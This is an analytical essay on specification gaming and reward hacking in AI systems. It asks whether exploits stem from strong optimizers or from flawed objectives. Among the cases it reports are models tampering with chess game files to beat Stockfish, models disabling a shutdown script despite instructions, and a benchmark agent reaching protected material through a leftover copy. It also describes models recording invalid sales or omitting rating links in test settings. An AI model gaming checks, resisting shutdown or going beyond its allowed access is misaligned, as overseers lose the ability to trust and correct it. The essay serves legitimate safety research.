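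*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes many similar cases. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Recognising cows by the grass around them is one example. In a small demonstration of their own, the researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned where the shapes were, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

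A little arithmetic suggests why location was easy to learn. Let $p_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$, with white shapes on a black background. The sum

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{star corners}} p_i \;-\; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{moon corners}} p_i$$

is positive for every star and negative for every moon. A network can calculate it by giving each pixel one fixed weight. To recognise a star by its points, wherever it appears, the network has to combine many pixels in more complicated ways.

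Location isn't the easiest rule for every network. The network in the demonstration had a separate weight for each pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The data and objective would have been the same, so how easy a shortcut is to reach depends partly on the learner.

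Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. The story rests on one researcher's recollection from the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019.

### Exploits that came late

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), is the clearest evidence against a general rule that exploits come first. Hiders earned 1 point per step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. The boxes and ramps in the environment affected the reward only by changing who could see whom.

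| Strategy | Total training games, roughly | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders build shelters from boxes | 25 million | Legitimate |
| Seekers climb in with ramps | 100 million | Legitimate |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | 110 million | Legitimate |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million | Exploit of the physics |

To surf, a seeker first had to bring a box to a locked ramp and use the ramp to climb onto the box. The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last strategy to emerge. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that the team had not known the environment allowed some of the strategies.

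Surfing's late appearance somewhat exaggerates how hard it was to learn, because the seekers had little use for it while they could still use the ramps. But even counting from when the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers took about 270 million games to learn surfing, compared with about 75 million to learn to use ramps after the first shelters appeared.

The scale of training also mattered. Each network update normally used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never even learned to lock the ramps away. A laboratory with a smaller computing budget might well have reported that its agents chased one another and built shelters, but not that they surfed.

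An exploit also appeared early in hide-and-seek. The first version of the playground had no boundaries, and Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. They say the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that endless running with a box happened only rarely. The hide-and-seek team added boundary walls and a penalty of 10 points for straying too far.

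Another exploit required precision because, according to Packt Hub, seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard such exploits are to find. If an exploit takes three steps and only one in 20 choices works at each, a random search finds it once in 8,000 tries. The same search finds an eight-step solution once in 256 tries if half the choices work at each step.

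Repairs provide another kind of counter-evidence. After Popov and colleagues corrected their rewards, the arm stacked the bricks from 95.5 percent of 1,000 random starting positions. Sims's creatures and GenProg also did what their designers wanted after repairs. So the search could often reach the intended solution, and had gone elsewhere because the exploit was rewarded. However, researchers are more likely to publish a repaired experiment if it works. The physicists who wanted new arrangements of carbon atoms gave up after the second exploit.

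### Which exploits do people notice?

Easy exploits might dominate the catalogues because researchers are more likely to come across them. A loophole that takes minutes of training to find will appear in nearly every run, while one that takes weeks will appear only in the largest projects. If 50 experiments contain an easy exploit and 50 contain a hard one, and 90% of each group end before a hard exploit could appear, researchers will see 50 easy exploits and five hard ones, even though both kinds are equally common.

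A solution that appears unusually quickly can also be a sign of an exploit, as it was with Feldt's aircraft brakes. If the same controllers had appeared after a thousand generations, he might have taken them for a success. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) detect cheating by language models from how little of their reasoning they need to get the reward. This method would presumably miss a loophole that takes as much reasoning as the task itself.

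Other biases make the catalogues undercount exploits. Designers probably foresee the most obvious loopholes and close them before the experiment starts, so these never become cases. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a shortcut is indistinguishable from the intended rule as long as the test data resemble the training data. In StarCraft, the rising rewards looked like progress until somebody watched the agents. There is no good way to tell the net effect of all these biases, so the catalogues can't establish that most exploits are easier to reach than the solutions they replace. They do show that the exploit was easier to reach in several cases, and the StarCraft agents and the brick flipper show why.

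### What a longer search would find

If learners settle on exploits because exploits are easier to reach, more searching could lead to either more gaming or less. Both outcomes are possible for the learner with a three-step exploit and an eight-step solution if it tries sequences at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Tries | Has met the exploit | Has met the solution | Ends with the exploit if the solution scores higher | Ends with the exploit if the exploit scores higher |
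|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | Under 0.1% | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.5% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 78% | 22% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 100% |

When the exploit is easier to find but the intended solution scores higher, gaming is most common at a moderate level of search and disappears with more. If the exploit also scores higher, more search doesn't get rid of the gaming. If the exploit scores higher but is harder to find, as an intricate simulator bug might be, a weak search ends with the intended solution and a strong one with the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues expect this last pattern from very good algorithms, and box surfing fits it fairly well. So the frequency of gaming depends on the task and the search method as well as the flaw in the objective.

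The table is too optimistic about learners that settle into habits. Many reinforcement learners, including those in the StarCraft project, start with random actions and gradually reduce them to about 5 percent. If our learner has settled on the exploit by then, it chooses any particular other action only 1.25 percent of the time. Its chance of trying an eight-step solution that departs from its habit at every step is

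$$0.0125^8 \approx 6 \times 10^{-16},$$

or about one in 1.7 quadrillion. A million more tries would make practically no difference. Running a learner for longer is therefore not the same as making its search stronger, because strength depends on how much of the space of behaviours the search covers.

Popov and colleagues improved the coverage by starting some attempts partway through the task, at points that an already trained controller had reached. From there, the arm sometimes needed only the last few movements to complete a stack. With these starting points, all the agents learned to stack reliably from the plain reward for stacked bricks, from which they had learned nothing before. They no longer needed the rewards for reaching and grasping, so they could not earn a grasping reward by flipping a brick. In this case, a better search made it possible to use an objective with fewer loopholes.

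## Is gaming a fact about optimizers or about the people who specify?

Popov and colleagues improved their robot arm's search and no longer needed the reward that had led it to flip bricks. Sims kept his search and stopped his creatures from falling over to gain distance by changing what he measured. If either change can prevent an exploit, it isn't obvious whether the optimizer or the person who specified the goal was at fault. The claim that strong optimizers always find loopholes depends on the answer, because if gaming results mainly from human mistakes, better designers could make it rare however strong optimizers become.

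### The case against the designers

Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" (RL is reinforcement learning). The boat example fits this view, because its learner did score highly. Amodei and colleagues similarly write that maximizing a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so a better learner would not help. Repairs like Sims's are further evidence, because they left the search unchanged.

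Mistakes in reward functions are also easy to find when somebody checks. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 papers from leading venues on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They applied eight simple sanity checks wherever a paper gave enough detail, and found flaws in nearly every reward function.

One of their checks asks how many crashes a reward function tolerates. Suppose a completed trip earns $S$, a crash costs $C$ and a parked car earns nothing. If a driver crashes on a fraction $p$ of trips, the reward favours driving over staying parked whenever

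$$(1-p)S - pC > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{S}{S+C}.$$

If the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a completed trip, which a designer might think strict, driving still scores higher on average than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. Knox and colleagues found that even with the most cautious reward function they could check this way, driving would score higher than parking at crash rates far above those of drunk teenage drivers.

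For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts write rewards for an agent on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is for it to spend as little time hungry as possible. The experts tended to rate each situation by how good it seemed by itself, which is a mistake because a reinforcement learner maximizes total reward over time.

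Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is both hungry and thirsty. Each rating looks sensible. A round trip from the water takes six steps to reach the food, four steps of eating, and six thirsty steps back, and it earns 7 points in 16 steps. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns 8 points in the same time and never eats.

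These were experienced people, and the driving papers had passed review at good venues. So a defender of the specifier view has to argue that specifying goals is a skill at which nearly everyone is still poor, rather than blame gaming on a few careless designers.

### The case against the search

If nearly every objective is flawed, though, the flaws can't explain why some projects end in gaming and others don't. A flawed reward also doesn't always lead to gaming. A car trained on a reward that tolerates crashes may still drive reasonably well. On the optimizer view, people always make mistakes when they specify objectives, and search turns those mistakes into failures. People often give one another incomplete instructions, usually without disaster, because the person receiving them doesn't try thousands of interpretations and keep the one that rewards them most.

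Amodei and colleagues anticipated the objection that bad objectives merely reflect "failures in competence by individual designers". They replied that general causes make good objectives hard to write. Their main example is a goal that the agent can only partly observe. The office robot, for instance, could blank out its camera to avoid seeing a mess.

Amodei and colleagues note that, in theory, some reward based only on the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true goal. But it may have to account for events a long time apart. For instance, if the camera showed spilt coffee at nine and the robot did nothing about it, the reward would have to give no credit for a blank image at noon. They consider such rewards prohibitively hard to use in practice. It would therefore be harsh to call it a blunder when a designer compromises by rewarding "little visible mess".

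They make a similar point about damage a robot does while carrying out its task. Knocking over furniture is bad in a great many tasks, so if each designer has to list everything a robot must not break, designers who have never met will tend to leave out the same things. This fits the repeated mistakes in the catalogues, such as rewarding progress without penalizing retreat.

Dharna and colleagues answer the charge by appealing to experience. They write that most seasoned developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions, and that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation." This is professional opinion, and they give no count to support it. It is also a claim about objectives, so it supports the optimizer view only if one adds that a search will find the loopholes and prefer them.

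Some flaws have no human author. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a neural network to imitate the shooting game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements extinguished it. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy will fail in the actual game because it usually relies on situations where the imitation is wrong.

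Nobody wrote a rule that let players extinguish fireballs. A defender of the specifier view could correctly reply that people chose to train the controller in an imitation of the game and gave it access to the network's internal state, which made the trick easier to find. But if "human error" covers every decision to run an imperfect experiment, no case could count against the specifier view, and it no longer explains why one experiment goes worse than another.

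### Coils that an engineer would have spared

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma in place for nuclear fusion research. Martin Riedmiller and his colleagues worked with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne on a reinforcement learner to control the magnetic coils. The physicists there had spent years refining conventional controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them. Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Riedmiller describes the first success, when the network held the plasma stable for two seconds.

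The controller had done so partly with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again because they feared something would eventually break. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

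This case can be read as support for either view. The designers had left out a constraint that every physicist in the building knew, and adding it solved the problem. But Riedmiller also says that a human would never have used the coils in that way. An engineer given the same written goal would have spared the coils, drawing on knowledge that nobody thinks to write down. So whether the specification was good enough depended on the kind of optimizer.

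The plasma really was stable, so this is a milder exploit than the circling boat. It is also one of the few that could have damaged expensive equipment.

### The chess study

A dispute about language models raised the same question more sharply. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, expected that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason would bypass obstacles that people wanted them to respect in pursuit of their goals. Its researchers gave models access to a computer's command line and told them to win a game against a powerful chess engine, playing as Black and submitting their moves through a supplied program. They also suggested in the prompt that the models look around.

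The engine, Stockfish, was far too strong for the models to beat by ordinary play. Some edited the file that stored the position, tried to replace their opponent, or ran a copy of Stockfish to choose their moves. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often did this without prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Palisade Research later found a larger effect with o3, a newer OpenAI model. In its December 2025 summary, Palisade named o1 as the model in the original study, but the study's abstract lists o1-preview, and one of the researchers wrote that o1 itself never cheated.

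That summary was part of a fundraising post on the forum LessWrong, where readers argued about the study behind it. One critic held that bad instructions reveal something about the person who gives them. Suppose a homeowner points vaguely at part of his garden and asks some workers to clear up the mess. If they demolish a freshly painted summerhouse, he has learned something about the workers, but if they carry off an unlabelled sculpture made of sticks, he has learned only that he gives poor instructions.

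The critic thought the chess study was like the sculpture. The prompt told the models to win, gave them access to the files and did not forbid editing them. Programmers edit game files for honest reasons, such as testing how an engine behaves when it is losing. A model could reasonably have taken the task for a puzzle about the computer, so the critic considered "cheating" and "hacking" unfair words for what it did.

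Another reader replied that nobody had ever held specification gaming to this standard. The boat's task was ambiguous too, and people who call its circling an exploit don't mean that it was malicious. The boat also wouldn't have behaved differently if it had known more about racing. The same reader thought the study was informative because the instructions were only moderately bad, so it showed roughly how careful a user had to be.

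A researcher from Palisade replied that several models had received the same instructions and had not touched the files. If the prompt alone explained the behaviour, those models should have touched the files too. The critic could answer that the models read an ambiguous prompt in different ways, but then the models are part of the explanation.

The critic is right that an exploit under poor instructions is weak evidence of how a system would behave under good ones. However, the garden comparison assumes a worker who could have understood what the homeowner meant. A language model has read a great deal about chess and cheating, so it makes sense to ask whether it should have known better. The system that learned to steer the boat had only a screen and a score, with no instructions to interpret. Applied to the classical cases, this standard would always blame the designer and never the optimizer,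 whatever had happened.

### Changing one thing at a time

We can learn more by changing the optimizer and the objective one at a time than by arguing about blame. If the amount of gaming changes when only the optimizer is changed, the objective can't be the whole explanation.

The chess study gives some evidence that gaming depends on both the optimizer and the people who specify the task. Given the same prompt, some models edited the files and others didn't. Ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted such tricks once the prompt said that normal play would fail. That change in behaviour is also evidence that the specification matters, because the models stayed the same.

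The experiment is an imperfect version of the first test. Language models have already been trained on objectives that people wrote, and these objectives differ between companies, so replacing one model with another also changes the specifications behind it. The researchers also gave the models an instruction but no running score, so most of the search for a high score had taken place before the experiment began.

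An example from the game NetHack is closer to the classical cases. In one standard task, an agent has to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels of a dungeon. Earlier learning methods often failed. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues built a learner called Motif, which succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts, but they found that it did so without ever going down into the dungeon.

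The agent hunted for a yellow mold, a monster on the first level, then killed and ate it. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster look like a different one at each step. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted the task as complete. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their algorithm found it because it explored more deeply and so reached rarer parts of the game.

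A better search turned an existing flaw into gaming, as the optimizer view predicts. But Motif also received extra rewards based on a language model's ratings of what looks like progress in NetHack, so its full objective changed even though the success check stayed the same. The Minecraft agents described earlier are a cleaner comparison because they had the same flawed reward but different starting points. The agent that was already better at the basic skills did not use the glitch.

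The second test is easier to apply, because every successful repair is an example. In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and his colleagues used an evolutionary search to look for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. The search maximized a second model's estimate of how likely each answer was to be unsafe. It found prompts so strange that the second model rated harmless answers as unsafe, and the collection of prompts filled up with useless attacks. The team replaced the numerical score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

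A system called ACES had a similar problem. One language model wrote programming puzzles, and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The aim was to cover every combination of skills. The first model began to put comments at the top of simple puzzles, claiming that they needed advanced techniques, and the labeller copied the claims. The researchers then showed the labeller only the code. In both projects, researchers kept the optimizer and dealt with the exploit by changing the evaluation.

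Both tests are positive. A related study by Palisade Research shows that the two factors can also depend on each other. Some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even when instructed not to. Two outside researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, added a sentence giving the shutdown instruction priority over all others, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade tried the same sentence on other models and it did not bring the rate of resistance to zero, so how much the better instruction helped depended on the model.

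Booth and colleagues found the same dependence in ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward that experts tune by trial and error with one algorithm can work less well with another algorithm, or with different settings of the same one. A designer who tests a reward on one learner is therefore testing how the two work together.

### Optimizers that take the objective less literally

Two proposals show that, at least in theory, optimizers that use the same flawed objective can differ in how exposed they are to gaming, so gaming does not come from flawed objectives alone.

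Jessica Taylor described the first in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary behaviours, such as recorded games by human players, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If a behaviour has probability $\gamma$ among the ordinary ones, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{q}.$$

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 human runs of CoastRunners circles in the lagoon, and that these runs score highest. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring run always circles. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1 percent circles once in 100 attempts on average, and otherwise picks one of the highest-scoring ordinary runs. The quantilizer uses the same flawed score and needs no information about the flaw.

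The quantilizer's protection depends on exploits being rare among ordinary behaviours. If one run in 100 circled, the same quantilizer would circle every time. Starting from random behaviour could be worse, since random bodies fall over far more often than they walk. A quantilizer also misses any excellent solution that nobody has come close to trying, and Move 37 might have been one.

Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions in a specification "instead of gaming them". Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had proposed something of this kind in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. If $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind, $f$ the written objective and $U$ a guess at the true one, the agent calculates

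$$P(U \mid f, M) \propto P(f \mid U, M)\,P(U).$$

The middle term is the probability that a designer who wanted $U$ and was thinking of $M$ would have written $f$. In the paper's example, a robot's designer thinks only about grass and dirt paths, and the robot then meets lava. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the reward carries no information about lava. The robot remains unsure whether lava is dangerous, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around.

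This would not automatically have prevented the exploit in the boat race. The method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designers had in mind. If they named the actual track as that environment, the agent would infer that they wanted it to circle. They would have to explain that they had pictured a course without a lagoon, and a designer who could say that might have noticed the problem anyway. The method therefore helps most with surprises after training, whereas the boat's exploit, like most of the classical cases, appeared during training.

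### A property of the pair

Dharna and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the interaction of the objective, the environment, what the agent observes and what it can do. Their clearest example is a Pokémon agent that got stuck in its starting town. On this view, gaming depends on the reward and the learner together, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

One of their other cases makes the point especially well. A training method called PAIRED uses three learners. One of them sets challenges, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The challenger and the antagonist both earn the difference between the two scores,

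$$R_{\text{antagonist}} - R_{\text{protagonist}},$$

which should produce challenges that are possible but that the protagonist hasn't yet mastered. When Michael Dennis and his colleagues tried this with a simulated robot, the challenger's task was to apply forces to the robot as it moved. It seemed to work out which of the two it was dealing with, and it pushed the protagonist much harder. The difference in scores grew, and the training failed.

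The researchers never fully established how the challenger told the two learners apart. The learners may have begun to move differently. If so, the objective became exploitable only once their behavior diverged, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading the formula.

A calculation shows why people who study such cases can disagree in good faith. Suppose an objective has a serious flaw with probability $a$, and a search finds and prefers the exploit, if there is one, with probability $b$. Gaming then occurs at the rate $ab$. Researchers in a laboratory where $a$ stays at 0.9 while $b$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 will see gaming rise from 9 to 81 percent as their searches improve, and will conclude that gaming is about optimizers. If researchers in another laboratory always use strong searches, with $b$ at 0.9, and their objectives vary from $a$ = 0.1 to $a$ = 0.9, they will see the same range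 of gaming rates and blame the designers.

Both laboratories would be right about their own experiments. But either kind of finding holds only for the mix of objectives and searches that produced it, and the classical record includes no description of the mix behind its cases.

This makes it harder to defend the general claim that strong optimizers will game any imperfect objective. If gaming depends on the particular pairing of optimizer and objective, strength and imperfection are not enough. The exploit must also be within the optimizer's reach and score higher than the intended solutions that the search can find. Adding both conditions would make the claim almost true by definition, since an optimizer that can reach two behaviours and keeps the higher-scoring one will keep the exploit. The interesting question would then be how often real tasks meet these conditions.

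The two sides of the pair aren't equally easy to change. Krakovna and colleagues warn that people's ability to specify tasks has to keep up with agents' ability to find new solutions. If searches improve quickly while specifications stay the same, searches will reach more of the existing exploits, as happened in NetHack. But the designers of an experiment choose both the optimizer and the specification, so they can respond with a better objective, a more cautious optimizer or, as with the tokamak, a shorter list of things the optimizer may touch.

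## What evidence would count against the general claim?

The general claim seems to fail if a strong optimizer works on an imperfect objective and no gaming appears. A defender could still reply that the optimizer was too weak to find the exploit, that the objective was not really imperfect, or that there was an exploit and nobody noticed it.

Sometimes these replies are correct. The hide-and-seek agents began surfing on boxes only after about 380 million games, so a laboratory that stopped at 100 million would have missed the exploit. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) describes a programming test in which an agent looked up protected material in the project's stored history. The researchers blocked that route and replayed the agent's commands, which then failed. But in one of seven new attempts, an agent reached the material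 through a copy left elsewhere on the machine.

The replies become a problem when a defender can use them whatever the evidence is. For example, if "imperfect" means "exploitable by a strong optimizer", the general claim becomes that strong optimizers exploit the objectives that strong optimizers exploit. This is true by definition, so the circling boat is not evidence for it.

The literal claim is false under the definition of "imperfect" used so far. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans. This objective is imperfect because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), while the owner would prefer the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. Yet the highest-scoring of the robot's eight possible plans is to clean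 all three rooms, which is also what the owner wants most. A search can try all eight plans, so the lack of a loophole can't be explained by a weak optimizer or an exploit that nobody has noticed.

A defender of the general claim can fairly reply that real tasks have far more than eight plans, but that reply reduces the claim from what happens in every case to what usually happens.

### Two versions that could fail

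To test such a claim, researchers must measure strength, imperfection and gaming separately, and choose the measures before they see the results. Karwowski and colleagues did this in their small simulated worlds. They measured strength by a number that controls how much the learner favours high-scoring actions over random ones. They measured imperfection by the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is zero only if the two rank all policies identically, and gaming by the fall in the true reward.

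In realistic tasks, gaming is the hardest of the three to measure. Two Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 successful runs as earned or unearned. They agreed on 34, and in all five disagreements, the same person labelled the run unearned. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by planting known loopholes in 21 games and counting how often models use them, but it can't count exploits that nobody planted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers test language models, recommends that reports of gaming state the rule for judging an exploit, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

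With such measures in place, the general claim can take two testable forms. The first is about rates:

- **Rate version:** of the imperfect objectives that people write for a stated kind of task, optimizers above a stated strength game more than half.

To test the rate version of the claim, researchers could draw 100 such objectives at random and run a strong optimizer on each. If 39 or fewer runs ended in gaming, the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gaming rate would lie below one half, and the claim would fail for that kind of task.

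The other form of the claim is about the effect of an optimizer's strength. For a fixed set of imperfect objectives, let $g(s)$ be the share gamed by optimizers of strength $s$.

- **Strength version:** over a stated range of strengths, $g(s_2) > g(s_1)$ whenever $s_2 > s_1$.

This version fails if $g$ falls, or if it stays level in an experiment large enough to detect a rise. The set of objectives must stay the same, or a change in $g$ might come from better or worse specifications. This version could plausibly fail, because when an exploit is easy to reach but the intended solution scores higher, a thorough search should game less than a moderate one.

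The study by Pan and colleagues, in which the true reward fell in five of nine settings, is designed much like a test of both versions of the general claim. But nine hand-made proxies are too few to settle either one.

### Laws with exceptions

Both versions allow exceptions, which may seem unscientific. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must rule out something we could observe. A universal law rules out every exception, but "gaming is common" is compatible with any single result. Popper saw the same problem with claims about probability, since a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. He proposed a rule that scientists treat very improbable results as refutations if they can reproduce them. The cut-off of 39 in 100 is a rule of this kind.

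In 1970, Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists seldom abandon a theory after one failed prediction, and that they are often right not to. He judged the changes they made to save the theory by whether those changes led to new predictions that came true. Someone defending the general claim by saying "the optimizer was too weak" meets this standard if they predict that a particular stronger search will find the exploit, and it does, but not if they repeat the explanation after every negative result and never run the stronger search.

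Many useful laws also hold only when other things are equal. For example, a higher price reduces sales unless buyers' incomes rise at the same time. This exception is legitimate because economists can measure incomes without looking at sales. Likewise, someone who defends the general claim by saying that an optimizer was too weak to find a loophole needs evidence of that weakness other than its failure to find one.

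### Imperfect proxies that worked

A counterexample needs a strong optimizer that produces the intended result even though its objective has a known flaw. AlphaGo's victories don't qualify, because its objective was to win at Go, which is what its designers wanted.

The simulated arm that stacked toy bricks does count as evidence against the general claim, at least for the strength of search its designers used. An arm that held a brick in the air for a whole attempt could earn up to 37.5 points. An arm that fumbled until the last 30 steps and then kept the bricks stacked, at 1 point per step, would earn little more than 30. The designers would surely have preferred the late stack, so the reward could give the worse behaviour a higher score. Yet the trained arm nearly always stacked the bricks.

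The flaw did no harm because it affected only mediocre scores. A quick stack earns far more than the other two behaviours, so a better search would favour it even more strongly. A defender of the general claim can still say that a very strong search might find a simulator bug that fakes a stack, which is possible but untested.

The repair program Prophet is a weaker example because its success came partly from the order in which it tried patches. Its first patch to pass the tests was often correct, although most passing patches were wrong.

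Cases like these are hard to collect. When a project works, its researchers have little reason to look for flaws in the objective that the optimizer never exploited, and even less reason to publish them. So although few negative cases have been documented, that is poor evidence that they are rare.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

The best evidence for the strength version comes from reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. Testing what happens when a language model optimizes against one requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judges are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

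They then optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-$n$, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They could look up the gold score of every answer, so they could detect any fall in quality.

Let $d$ measure how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) For best-of-$n$, the gain in the gold score closely followed

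$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. At twice that distance it is back where it started, and beyond that the optimized answers are worse than the original ones. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results well when they tried up to 60,000. This is the kind of new prediction that Lakatos wanted. The experiment could also have counted against the strength version, because the gold score would have kept rising if the proxy's errors had been independent and followed a bell curve.

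However, this result is about searching harder, and the larger model did not make the problem worse. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that bigger models exploit a proxy more.

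The distance $d$ is also a poor way to compare different kinds of optimizer. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement. Comparing evolution with reinforcement learning, for example, would require another measure of strength, such as the proxy score each reaches.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality.

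How much optimization is safe depends on the proxy, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in detail. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

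where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity as $d^2$. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6. So, leaving constants aside, 500 times as much data only about doubles the amount of useful optimization.

In the experiments, the peak gold score rose with the square root of $\log M$, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The strength version should therefore specify that extra search against a learned proxy becomes harmful only past a certain point, and that a better proxy moves that point further away.

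### Eight settings with built-in loopholes

Language models that act on written instructions are harder to study this way, because nobody can look up the true value of everything they do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings built with exploits defined beforehand. In one, a programming problem comes with a faulty test that expects a wrong answer, so a program can pass every test only by departing from the problem's description. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a customer service assistant is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the exploit is to leave out the link more often for angry customers.

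The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. Gaming increased in all four, by between 32 and 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between about 13 and 27 percent. On average, the rate quadrupled in the programming settings but rose by only 43 percent in the others. The training had included many programming problems, which may explain the difference.

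This supports the strength version, with two reservations. Some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all, so part of the increase in cheating may reflect greater skill at the task. Also, the reinforcement learning had optimized objectives other than those in the test. The experiment therefore shows that the training left models more inclined to game new tasks, but it did not test what happens when one optimizer searches harder for the same score.

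Giving a model a larger reasoning budget is closer to making it search harder. The researchers ran six models with low and high budgets, which for some of them meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). All six gamed more with the high budget. If the budget made no difference, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. But the effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three of the models, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with the high budget.

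Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce gaming. When they told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, the gaming rate in that setting fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which still gamed 7 percent of the time. Forbidding the specific exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but helped much less with programming. Ambiguous instructions can't explain the gaming that continued after an explicit ban. But a user would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

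None of this tests the rate version of the claim. All eight settings contain an easy exploit, because the researchers wanted even weaker models to be able to use it. The results show how often models use an exploit when one is available, but not how often ordinary objectives contain one.

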